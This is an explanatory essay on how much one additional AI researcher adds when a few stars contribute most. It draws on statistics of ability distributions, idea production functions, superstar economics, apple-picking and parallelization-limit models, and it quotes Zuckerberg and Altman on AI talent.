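# The Value of One More AI Researcher When a Few Contribute Most

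## The question and the concepts it needs

The marginal researcher is the next person to join a research group, and their value is the progress that would not have happened without them. In AI, this value affects how many people a company should hire and what it should pay them. It also matters for forecasts of AI progress, some of which use the number of researchers as an input. The value is hard to estimate because researchers differ so much. If a few of them account for most of the progress, headcount could be a poor predictor of how fast the field moves.

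If a laboratory of 1,000 researchers hires 100 more who are, on average, as able as the existing staff, how much faster does its research go? The speedup could be higher or lower than the 10% increase in staff.

A new researcher can contribute directly by running experiments and coming up with ideas. They may also turn out to be a star, someone who contributes far more than most researchers, even if nobody could tell when they were hired. And they may help the laboratory's existing stars, for example by building tools they use or taking over some of their time-consuming work. But a new hire can also reduce the stars' output, since somebody has to train and manage newcomers.

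The first two channels overlap, so it is easy to count the same value twice. Suppose each hire has a 1% chance of being worth fifty ordinary researchers and otherwise is worth one. Each hire's expected output is then about 1.5 ordinary researchers, and a third of that comes from the chance of being a star. Adding a bonus for "might be a star" would count that third twice. The chance still deserves separate treatment because it makes the results of hiring so uneven. More than a third of groups of 100 such hires would contain no star at all.

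### Marginal and average value

A group's average value per researcher is its total progress divided by its headcount. The marginal value, which is the progress one more researcher would add, can differ greatly from this average. The next hire may be less able than earlier hires, repeat work a colleague is already doing, or spend their days waiting for computing power.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) point out in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the average ability of researchers falls whenever an expansion draws in people who are less able than the existing average. This effect, called quality dilution, is likely when the most able people would have become researchers anyway. It need not happen in a field that has kept able people out, because the next person to join could be better than the current average.

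### Before the work and after it

Ex post performance is what each person's finished work turned out to be worth. A laboratory choosing whom to hire must rely on ex ante performance, which is what it can expect of each person before the work is done.

Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, use a lottery to explain the difference between actual and expected outcomes. Winnings are very unequal ex post. But every ticket had the same chance of winning, so people who bought similar numbers of tickets had similar expected winnings.

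Research could work the same way. Suppose output equals ability times luck, the two are independent, and an employer can measure ability but not luck. The best prediction of a person's output is then their ability times average luck. If ability varies modestly and luck varies a lot, output will be very unequal, but the predictions will be close together. Ability will still correlate with output, so a correlation does not show that an employer could have predicted who would produce the most.

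Citation records can also exaggerate differences in ability, because scientists may cite a paper partly because others already cite it, as 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) notes. The guess in both texts is still that expected performance is quite unequal in complex work such as science, though 80,000 Hours expects it to be less unequal than past results would suggest.

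If employers can see ability before hiring, a laboratory can get more stars by finding them and paying them, but if luck mostly determines who becomes a star, it has to hire more people.

### Normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions

A normal distribution is a bell curve in which values cluster symmetrically around the average and become rare extremely quickly as they get further from it. Height among adults of one sex is close to normal, and nobody is twice as tall as the average.

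A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm is normally distributed. Values are then symmetric around the median in ratio terms, so about as many people have less than half the median as have more than twice the median. Incomes roughly follow this distribution, except at the very top.

In a Pareto distribution, or power law, the share of cases above a value x is (m/x)^α, where m is the minimum and α sets how quickly the tail thins. Large fortunes are the usual example. If α is 2, a quarter as many people have over $20 million as have over $10 million, and the same ratio holds for $2 billion and $1 billion. In a lognormal distribution, that ratio shrinks as the amounts rise.

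Daniel and Todd ask the reader to imagine people entering a room one at a time. Once the room is fairly full, each new tallest person is about a centimetre taller than the previous one, but each new richest person may be richer than the previous one by a growing margin. The first billionaire may own more than everyone else in the room combined.

"Heavy-tailed" here means loosely that a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. This is a matter of degree, and the degree can vary widely within one type of distribution. In a lognormal distribution, it depends on the standard deviation of the logarithm. The top 1% account for about 3.4% of the total when that standard deviation is 0.5, 9% when it is 1, and 37% when it is 2. Daniel and Todd give 3.7% for the top 1% in jobs such as cook, using a *normal* distribution, so a lognormal distribution with a small standard deviation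 can be no more unequal than a normal one.

Lognormal and Pareto distributions are also hard to tell apart in real data. Daniel and Todd cite a reanalysis of 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws, which found that only one clearly was. The choice of distribution hardly affects how well we can describe the people already in a sample, but it greatly affects estimates of how good the best person in a million would be, because a Pareto predicts a much higher value for that person than a lognormal does.

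### Why multiplied skills give a lognormal

The physicist William Shockley speculated in 1957 that publishing a paper requires eight abilities. A scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, be determined enough to submit, and persist through revisions. Someone 25% better than a colleague at each of the eight produces about six times as much if output is the product of these abilities (1.25 to the eighth power), but only 25% more if output is their sum.

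When output is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, provided no single one dominates. The logarithm of output is therefore close to normal, which makes output approximately lognormal.

People often conclude too much from this argument. Daniel and Todd note that products can also converge to other heavy-tailed shapes, including a power law, for instance when output cannot fall below some minimum. The skills also have to vary a fair amount for output to be very unequal. If each of Shockley's eight skills varies by about 15% around its typical level, as IQ scores do, the top 1% of scientists produce only about 3% of the total. With a spread of about 35% in each skill, their share rises to 9%.

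It is also unsettled whether skills multiply. Daniel and Todd mention a meta-analysis of job performance that supports adding them instead, though it mostly covers ordinary jobs and may not apply to research.

### The idea production function

Economists who study growth usually relate research to progress with a single equation:

new ideas per year = A^φ × (qL)^λ

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the standard version, with A, φ, λ and the number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu replace the number of researchers with research labour, which is headcount times average ability. The equation above combines Jones's version with this change.

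- **A** is the stock of ideas already found. Economists usually measure it by productivity. For AI it might be how efficiently algorithms use computing power.
- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **q** is their average ability, so qL is the effective research labour.
- **φ** is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. When it is positive, existing ideas help researchers find more ("standing on the shoulders of giants"). When it is negative, the easy ideas are gone and each new one takes more work ("fishing out").
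- **λ** is the parallelization exponent, which allows for duplicated effort. At 1, doubling research labour doubles the flow of ideas. At 0.5, it takes four times the labour to get twice the flow.

Growth is measured as a percentage, and a given percentage improvement gets harder to achieve whenever φ is below 1, even if φ is positive and each researcher is producing more new ideas than before. Writers who say that "ideas are getting harder to find" often mean this, rather than the stronger claim that each researcher is producing fewer new ideas.

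Back to the laboratory. On the day the 100 people arrive the stock of ideas is the same as it was the day before, so φ has no bearing on the immediate speed-up. It governs what happens later, as the faster pace uses up the easier improvements sooner. The immediate effect depends on λ and on how able the new people are:

| The 100 new hires | Speed-up if λ = 1 | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
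| All equal to the existing average | 10% | 4.9% |
| All equal to the existing *median* researcher | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 99 equal to the average, plus one star worth 50 | 14.9% | 7.2% |

The middle row assumes, purely for illustration, that ability in the laboratory is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1. A few people at the top then pull up the average, so about 69% of researchers fall below it and the median researcher has only 61% of average ability. When the tail is heavy, a researcher of average ability is therefore distinctly better than a typical one.

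The equation also gives the marginal value of a single hire, which is the group's average value per researcher multiplied by λ and by the hire's ability relative to the average. If λ is 0.5, a hire of average ability adds half the average value per researcher, and a hire has to be twice as able as the average to add the full average value.

Low λ (duplication) and falling q (dilution) are easy to confuse because both make progress grow more slowly than headcount. Ekerdt and Wu explain that duplication gets worse for as long as the number of researchers rises, while dilution depends on the share of the workforce in research and stops when that share stops growing. A forecaster who mistakes dilution for duplication will be too pessimistic about the long run.

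The heavy tail enters this equation only through q, which is an average. The equation therefore gives the same result for a laboratory of 1,000 equally able people as for one with ten exceptional researchers and 990 weak ones, provided their total ability is the same. In the equation, ten researchers of ability 1 are a perfect substitute for one researcher of ability 10, which many people in AI would dispute. The equation also doesn't include who works with whom, so it omits the help that ordinary researchers give to stars. A higher λ could account for that help (Jones allows any positive value), but it would not distinguish the benefit of having more people from the benefit of having the right people work together.

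### Two positions

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is the most prominent advocate of relying on a few stars. In June 2026 he argued that a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers are enough for major advances, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*. He had earlier compared Meta's core AI team of about 50 to a boat in which everyone must contribute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, quotes him as saying that one person who does not pull their weight has a "huge negative effect", which would put the marginal value of a weak hire below zero. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, offers a reason why numbers might not make up for quality. Laboratories have computing power for only a limited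 number of experiments, so much depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying, and two very good researchers may not match one with better taste. Fortune (2025) relayed estimates that only about 2,000 people in the world can push frontier AI research forward.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the supply is much larger. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports that he described the industry as betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" but added that tens or even hundreds of thousands could probably do this kind of work. (Meta was trying to hire away his staff at the time, so he had a motive to say the supply was large, just as Zuckerberg has a motive to defend what he pays.) Jones makes a similar point about research in general: fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do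 it, and many potential Einsteins never get the education or the opportunity. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, object to the idea of the lone star and argue that teams and strong institutions do the most consequential work. They cite the detection of gravitational waves, CRISPR gene editing and the prediction of protein structures, which took dozens to thousands of people. Those cases are good evidence that stars need many others around them, but weaker evidence about the value of adding one more person to a team that is already large.

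Zuckerberg and Altman could both be right about the facts. Even if 100,000 people are capable of a breakthrough, a company that cannot tell which of them will make one may pay an enormous premium for the few who already have.

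## How a larger pool changes the number and quality of the best: the arithmetic

Suppose that AI research grows from 1,000 people to 10,000. The effect on the top of the field depends mostly on how the first 1,000 were selected. If they were drawn roughly at random from everyone who could do the work, the 9,000 newcomers will include about nine times as many stars as the incumbents. If they were already the 1,000 most able people, none of the newcomers will be better than the weakest incumbent. Real fields lie between these extremes, but the extremes are easier to calculate.

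### Newcomers as able as the incumbents

Under random entry, newcomers come from the same distribution of ability as the people already in the field. If one person in 500 reaches a given level of ability, a field of 1,000 contains two such people on average and a field of 10,000 contains twenty. The expected number rises tenfold for any level and any distribution. Total ability also rises tenfold, and average ability stays the same.

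The ability of the single best person rises by much less, and the amount depends heavily on the distribution of ability. If each person has probability F(x) of falling below ability x, all K people fall below it with probability F(x)^K. Jones (2022) uses this in *Recipes and Economic Growth* to prove a general result about the best of K draws. For any continuous distribution, when K is large, K times the share of the distribution above the best draw behaves like a random number with an average of 1. So the best of 1,000 people is typically a one-in-a-thousand person, and the best of 10,000 is typically a one-in-ten-thousand person. The gain from the larger pool is the difference in ability between those two people.

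Under a Pareto distribution, the share of people with ability above x is (m/x)^α. In a field of K people, we can estimate the ability of the best one by setting that share to 1/K, which gives x = m × K^(1/α). Ten times as many people therefore make the best one 10^(1/α) times as able, or 4.6 times if α is 1.5 and 3.2 times if α is 2. This factor is the same whether the field starts with 100 people or 100,000.

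Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of ability is normal, so the calculation needs the expected maximum of K normal draws. It has no exact formula, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, and the usual shortcut, √(2 ln K), is too high (3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 draws, when the true figure is 3.2). Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a better one:

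expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln K) + 0.942)^4

This comes to 3.242 for 1,000 people and 3.857 for 10,000, a difference of 0.615 standard deviations. To turn that into a ratio of abilities, multiply it by the standard deviation of log ability and take the exponential. If the log standard deviation is 1, the best person becomes about 1.8 times as able. If it is 0.42, the factor is only about 1.3. (Shockley's eight multiplied skills give roughly these two spreads when each skill varies by 35% and by 15%.)

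The lognormal factor also shrinks as the field grows. With a log standard deviation of 1, going from 10 people to 100 makes the best one 2.6 times as able, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 makes the best one 1.7 times as able. Jones lists the lognormal maximum as growing with exp(√log K), which has the right general shape but leaves out constants, so it is unsuitable for calculating these factors. If ability has a hard ceiling, the best person in a big field may already be so close to it that adding more people barely improves the best.

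These are typical values, and by luck the smaller field may still have the best researcher. If a field of 1,000 and a field of 10,000 are drawn from the same distribution, each of the 11,000 people is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 1 in 11 chance that the best is in the smaller field, whatever that distribution is.

By the same reasoning, if the laboratory of 1,000 hires 100 people like its existing staff, the chance that one of them becomes its best researcher is 100/1,100, or about 9%, whether or not the distribution of ability has a heavy tail. How much better the new best is than the old one does depend on the tail. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 2, a newcomer who becomes the best is on average twice as able as the previous best. The average improvement is about 35% under a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, and about 12% under one with a log standard deviation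 of 0.42.

If progress depends on total ability, a tenfold expansion of the pool is worth a factor of ten before accounting for duplicated work. If progress depended only on the single best person, the expansion would be worth a factor of 1.8 in the middling lognormal case. In that case, the best person accounts for about 1.6% of total ability in a field of 1,000 and 0.3% in a field of 10,000. Most of the gain from a larger pool then comes from having more very good people, and only a small part comes from having a better top researcher.

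### A field that already has the best people

Now suppose the field ranks a million people perfectly and takes the top 1,000, or 0.1%. It then expands to the top 10,000, or 1%.

If ability is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, the top 0.1% of the population have 1.8% of its total ability and the top 1% have 9.2%. Expanding a field from the top 0.1% to the top 1% therefore increases headcount tenfold but total ability only about fivefold, so average ability halves. Every newcomer is less able than the weakest incumbent. On average, the newcomers are 45% as able as the incumbents, and the least able newcomer is less than half as able as the weakest incumbent.

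In the idea production function, this expansion multiplies the immediate flow of ideas by 5 if the parallelization exponent λ is 1, and by 2.2 if λ is 0.5. With random entry, the multipliers would have been 10 and 3.2.

A heavier tail makes the contrast between the two cases starker:

| Distribution of ability | Random entry, 1,000 to 10,000: best person | Perfect sorting, top 0.1% to top 1%: total ability | Perfect sorting: average ability |
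|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.42 | × 1.3 | × 7.5 | × 0.75 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | × 1.8 | × 5.0 | × 0.50 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | × 4.6 | × 2.2 | × 0.22 |

Under a Pareto distribution, a pool ten times larger makes the best person 10^(1/α) times better if entry is random, and makes the average worse by the same factor if sorting is perfect. A heavy tail alone therefore doesn't show whether widening the pool would help much. It favors widening if able people are outside the pool, but if they are already inside, it suggests widening would add little.

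### Imperfect selection

Every field selects people imperfectly, though rarely at random. Suppose instead that the field ranks the million people by a signal, such as exam results or referees' opinions, that has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of ability. It takes the top 1,000 and later the top 10,000. The standard deviation of log ability is again 1.

| How the field selects | Number of the 1,000 most able people it has, with 1,000 places | With 10,000 places | Total ability | Average newcomer (population average = 1) |
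|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 1,000 | 1,000 | × 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Signal with correlation 0.5 | 54 | about 230 | × 7.1 | 3.2 |
| At random | 1 | 10 | × 10 | 1.0 |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, which would be respectable for a hiring test, the field misses about 95% of the most able people when it has 1,000 places. Expanding brings in roughly 175 more of them, which quadruples their number in the field. The random field gains only nine, though its gain is larger in proportion. Average ability in the field still falls by 29%, so a fall in average ability does not mean that an expansion failed to find exceptional people.

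Under perfect ranking, the newcomers are weaker than the incumbents, but each is worth about eight people chosen at random from the population. If a field selects people well, its marginal researcher is below the field's average but still very able by outside standards.

The value of widening the pool therefore depends on whether able people were previously left out and whether they get the new places. Selection on a noisy signal misses some of them by chance. Others are never ranked because they lack money, schooling or a visa, and they can be as able as the incumbents or more so. When Altman says that tens or hundreds of thousands of people could do frontier research, he implies that selection into AI research is far from perfect. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether he is right. We need evidence, for instance on whether researchers' average ability fell as fields grew, or on what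 happened when people gained access to research.

### Breakthroughs as independent chances

So far "best" has meant the most able person. A simpler model assumes that every researcher has the same small chance p of making a breakthrough, regardless of ability. If these chances are independent, n researchers produce at least one breakthrough with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, this is 10% for 100 researchers, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

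Here the value of the marginal researcher falls from the start, because only the first breakthrough counts. The first researcher adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, the thousandth adds a bit over a third as much, and the five-thousandth adds about 1/150 as much. If each breakthrough were a different useful advance, every researcher would add the same amount, and the expected number of breakthroughs would be 0.1, 1 and 5 for groups of 100, 1,000 and 5,000.

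The pattern changes when a goal needs several ideas. Suppose each researcher has useful ideas at random, at an average rate of r per year. Over T years, n researchers can expect n × r × T useful ideas, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. If the goal needs k ideas, the probability of success is the probability of getting at least k. For a given k, this depends only on the product n × r × T, so doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as doubling the time or finding researchers who have ideas twice as often.

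In the table below, each researcher contributes 0.001 of a useful idea on average over the life of the project. The gains are in percentage points.

| Researchers | Chance of success if one idea is enough | Gain from 100 more | Chance of success if five are needed | Gain from 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.5 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 1.3 | 5% | 0.9 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 0.2 | 37% | 2.0 |
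| 8,000 | 99.97% | less than 0.01 | 90% | 0.6 |

If success requires five ideas, adding a hundred researchers helps a group of 4,000 about ten times as much as it helps a group of 1,000. An additional researcher matters most when the expected number of ideas is about one less than the number needed, so about four in this example. Returns to adding people increase up to that point and diminish after it. When the expected number of ideas is far below the number needed, k, the chance of success is roughly proportional to n^k, where n is the number of researchers. Doubling the staff could then multiply the chance of success by almost 32, but it would still be tiny, and a funder might reasonably prefer a different project.

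This model also works when people have different chances of a breakthrough. If all of the chances are small, the probability of at least one breakthrough depends almost entirely on the sum of the chances, so one person with a 1% chance is worth about ten people with a 0.1% chance each. Stars matter by raising the average chance, much as they raise the average in the idea production function. The model can also represent the view that some breakthroughs are out of reach for ordinary researchers, by setting those researchers' probability to zero.

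### Drawing ideas instead of people

Economists have applied the same mathematics to ideas. In these models, every idea is a draw from a distribution of quality, and a new idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) builds on a search model that Evenson and Kislev published in 1976. In Kortum's model, researchers have ideas at a constant rate and patent those that improve on all earlier ones.

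The hundredth idea has a 1/100 chance of being the best so far, because each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of improvements after K ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K, which is close to ln K + 0.58. A thousand ideas yield about 7.5 improvements and ten thousand yield about 9.8, so the extra nine thousand ideas add a little over two. These counts also hold for any continuous distribution.

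The distribution does determine the size of each improvement. Kortum proves that only a Pareto distribution makes the average percentage improvement independent of how good the existing technology is. With Pareto draws, steady growth in the number of researchers produces a steady flow of improvements and steady productivity growth. Kortum wanted this result because US research employment had risen sixfold over about four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant (Kortum 1997, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, the published version of the work).

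The model implies that a one-off expansion in headcount gives a burst of progress that fades. Say 1,000 people have each tried one idea a year for 20 years, and the field then jumps to 10,000 people. In the first year, improvements come about eight times as fast as they would have without the expansion. Twenty years later they come less than twice as fast, because the larger field has used up the easy improvements, which is one mechanism behind "fishing out". The best idea remains better than it would have been without the expansion, by a factor of about 2.3 after those twenty years if α is 2.

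Researchers may also learn where to look for better ideas. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, points out that if researchers keep drawing ideas from the same distribution, a constant number of them will eventually make almost no progress. With α = 2, once the state of the art is ten times better than the worst possible discovery, only one discovery in a hundred improves on it. But if each advance raises the quality of later ideas, a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate. The 1997 version of the model allows for this kind of learning.

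Jones questions whether the draws are Pareto. He treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes and each new ingredient doubles the number. With that many draws, even a thin tail produces steady exponential growth. If the draws come from an exponential distribution, the best of K draws grows with ln K. Going from 1,000 recipes to 10,000 then improves the best by a third, but going from N ingredients to 10N makes it ten times better. The value of an extra researcher therefore depends heavily on whether they try one more idea or add an ingredient that everyone can combine with all the others.

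Jones's evidence is mostly patent counts. Kortum had noted that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with his model. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them of US origin. According to Jones, Kortum's model implies that this rise should have produced an eightfold increase in economic growth, which did not happen. Changes in patent law might explain some of the rise, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents, which researchers identified by how new their text was and how closely later patents resembled it. These rose more than twentyfold over the century, though they were fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. This is decent evidence against a fixed Pareto distribution with a constant flow of improvements, but weaker evidence for recipes, because patent counts are a poor measure of how much each idea was worth.

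One objection is that nobody can evaluate 2^N recipes. The economist George Akerlof reportedly said that most such combinations are "like chicken ice cream", and Jones replies that researchers can dismiss those at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. If so, much of a researcher's value lies in knowing what not to try, which is close to what people in AI mean by research taste.

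### When independence fails

All of this assumes that one draw tells you nothing about the next. In research, that is often false.

Duplication is the most familiar problem. If 1,000 researchers form 100 groups of ten, and everyone in a group tries the same idea, they have only 100 separate chances. If each idea has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of a breakthrough is about 10%, compared with 63% if every researcher tried a different idea. This is close to a worst case, because groups may execute their ideas better than individuals would. Jones leaves correlated draws out of his model, but expects his results to hold if the correlation between recipes falls quickly as they share fewer ingredients.

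A shared obstacle is worse, because adding people does not reduce the risk it poses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can make the breakthrough yet, perhaps because it needs more computing power than exists. Then even a million researchers cannot have more than a 50% chance of success. Each failure is also evidence that the problem cannot be solved yet. If 1,000 people have failed, and each had a 0.1% chance of success if the problem was solvable, the probability that it is solvable at present falls from 50% to about 27%, and the next researcher is worth correspondingly less.

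If five ideas have to come one after another and each takes at least three months to test, the work will take at least fifteen months no matter how many researchers there are. Adding researchers can shorten the search for each idea, but they would still have to wait for the test results.

Additional researchers can also be more valuable when their results depend on one another's. One person's discovery can raise everyone else's chances, and a published failure saves others from repeating it. Kortum left knowledge spillovers out of his 1994 model to keep it simple, and he thought it quite likely that adding them would reverse its conclusion that the economy does too much research. Researchers in the model also cannot choose which product to work on, whereas real ones can move to neglected problems. A thousand people who know what the others have tried can explore more approaches than a thousand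 working independently.

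## When several good researchers can replace one better one: models of research work

If researchers' chances of a breakthrough simply add up, ten people with a 0.1% chance each are worth as much as one person with a 1% chance. A laboratory should then hire whichever costs less, and a larger number of less exceptional researchers could replace Zuckerberg's couple of dozen elite ones. But the ten may all have the same ideas, or there may be ideas that none of them could have. The work may be impossible to divide among ten, or something other than a shortage of researchers may be holding up the project.

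### Superstars and experiment slots

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why the best performers in some professions earn far more than the second best, although most customers can barely tell them apart. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* summarises his answer as two conditions. The first is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so two mediocre concerts do not make up for missing a great one. The second is that one person can serve a huge market at little extra cost, as a singer can by selling the same recording to a hundred million people. Plumbers do not meet this condition because they can only fix one sink at a time.

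Epoch AI argues that AI researchers meet both conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user. A laboratory short of computing power cannot make up for badly chosen experiments by hiring more people to choose them.

In Epoch AI's example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them. A very good researcher gets insights from two, and other very good researchers get theirs from the same two, so the laboratory could hire fifty of them and still have only two insights.

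This conclusion depends on the very good researchers all getting their insights from the same experiments. If each got insights from a random two of the ten experiments, a pair would have 3.6 different insights on average, more than the star's three. Even a pair with one insight in common would have three between them, as many as the star.

In another version of the argument, overlap matters much less. Suppose a laboratory has room for ten experiments and taste determines which ones it runs. Three of the star's choices would produce insights, compared with two of anyone else's. Adding people would not help unless pooling their judgement improved the choices, because the ten slots are full. More computing power would help, because a very good researcher who ran fifteen experiments would also get three insights. Hiring the star in this laboratory has the same effect as running 50% more experiments,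 so the company should compare the star's pay with the price of those experiments.

Rosen's theory also explains how a small gap in ability can produce a large gap in pay. Suppose a company's models earn $20 billion a year, and a slightly better researcher would raise that by 0.5%. That researcher is worth $100 million a year more than the next candidate, provided the company can't get the same 0.5% by hiring several cheaper people. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), calculated an extreme case for chief executives. In their model, replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one raises the firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the top one earns over 500% more. They inferred these talent differences from a model fitted to the market, not from direct measurement. The figure also doesn't carry over to AI, because a firm has only one chief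 executive, whereas a laboratory can hire two researchers instead of one.

Pay gaps can be large even when several good researchers can replace one better one. Perri (2014) points out in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's model doesn't need imperfect substitutes, because more talented people can earn more by producing more. So if a star earns a hundred times as much as a colleague, we can't conclude that the star is a hundred times as able, or that replacing the colleague with a second star would speed up research a hundredfold.

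### Ideas out of reach

Some ideas may be too hard for most researchers, however many of them try. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes this with a tree whose apples stand for possible improvements. Humans can reach all the apples, but robots, which stand for AI agents, can reach only those below a certain height. The same reasoning applies to any two groups of researchers if one can reach ideas that the other can't.

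Their equation is:

apples remaining = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the robots' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and robots, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for h, but it is unrelated to the parallelization exponent.) The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and robots pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans pick.

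The same model can describe a star in place of the humans and ordinary researchers in place of the robots. Suppose the tree has 100 apples and ordinary researchers can reach 40 of them. Each $1 million spent on ordinary researchers hires many people, who together pick four-fifths of the apples still within their reach. For each $1 million spent on a star, the star picks a fifth of all the remaining apples.

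| Total spending | Apples picked by ordinary researchers alone | Apples picked by the star alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 32 | 20 |
| $2 million | 38.4 | 36 |
| $3 million | 39.7 | 48.8 |
| $10 million | 40 | 89.3 |

The first million dollars spent on ordinary researchers achieves as much as $1.7 million spent on the star. The second million adds much less, bringing the total to the equivalent of $2.2 million spent on the star. No amount spent on ordinary researchers achieves more than $2.3 million spent on the star would.

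A company with this tree should hire both ordinary researchers and the star. Cunningham and Shetty derive how much to spend on the ordinary researchers before switching to the star by setting the returns to the last dollar spent on each equal. With these numbers, the company should spend about $0.9 million on ordinary researchers and everything after that on the star. If the star cost ten times as much, so that $1 million bought only about 2% of the remaining apples, the switch would come at $2.4 million. The ordinary team's budget grows much more slowly than the star's price because each extra million spent on the team yields only a fifth as many apples as the million before.

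Ordinary researchers can also add more per dollar than a star once the star has done some of the work. After $3 million of the star's time, 51 apples remain, and about 20 of them are low. For the next $1 million, ordinary researchers would pick 16 apples, while the star would pick 10.

The model assumes that finding one apple gives no information about where the others are. It also assumes that all the limited workers can reach the same apples, that thinking is the only input, and that picking an apple never causes new ones to grow.

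Better coordination would change little in this example. If the ordinary researchers never searched the same place twice, their second million could raise the total from 38.4 apples to at most 40.

Diversity could change the result completely. Suppose a second team can also reach 40 apples, but which 40 doesn't depend on which ones the first team can reach. With $1 million each, the two teams pick 54 apples. Picking that many would take $3.5 million of the star's time, exactly twice what one team is worth. As in Epoch AI's example, several good researchers can replace a better one if they miss different things.

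The assumption that no new apples grow matters too. Cunningham and Shetty mention that human discoveries create openings for agents, but they leave this out of the model. They discuss a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Two of the records each saved 8% of the training time, one by borrowing a design from image recognition and the other by upgrading a software library, but later records kept building on the borrowed design. If picking high apples often makes low ones grow, a star's discoveries keep creating work for ordinary researchers, so hiring more stars makes ordinary researchers more valuable.

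As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that one agent's contribution to well-studied optimisation problems is worth between a week and a month of professional work. They expect each new generation of agents to achieve more, so the estimate applies only to agents of that date. It also provides little evidence about the gap between human researchers.

### A limit on how many can work at once

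In the idea production function, adding researchers speeds up progress however many there are already. Even when the parallelization exponent λ is only 0.5, a million times the labour produces ideas a thousand times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that in standard models of this kind, diminishing returns alone cannot halt progress.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator would let them run many of the tests at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

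Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let people divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. At any moment, this technology limits how much research labour a project can use. In the idea production function, we can represent the limit by replacing qL with the smaller of qL and a ceiling P.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 equally able researchers, λ is 0.5 and the ceiling is 4,000. Up to the ceiling, Trammell's model gives the same results as the standard one, so 4,000 researchers produce ideas twice as fast as 1,000. With 100,000 researchers, the standard model gives a tenfold speed-up, but Trammell's still gives only a twofold one, because researchers beyond the first 4,000 add nothing. A real ceiling would probably be less abrupt, with each new researcher adding less and less as the laboratory approached it.

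This difference is hard to detect in historical data. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. If so, most of those data come from below the ceiling, where a constant λ fits just as well. An economist could estimate λ perfectly from them and still badly mispredict the effect of a huge expansion.

Huge expansions are what Trammell has in mind. If AI systems can do all the work of AI research, better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Many forecasters expect this loop to make progress accelerate without limit. Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast the ceiling rises:

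- The ceiling rises at least as fast as research labour. It never gets in the way, and the standard forecast holds.
- The ceiling rises faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research labour. Progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

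Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. First, parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only something like faster chips would make each one finish sooner. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two AI agents that built the same two features within 13 minutes, and the second copies added nothing. One agent had posted a note claiming the second feature before starting on it, but the other hadn't checked the notes since.

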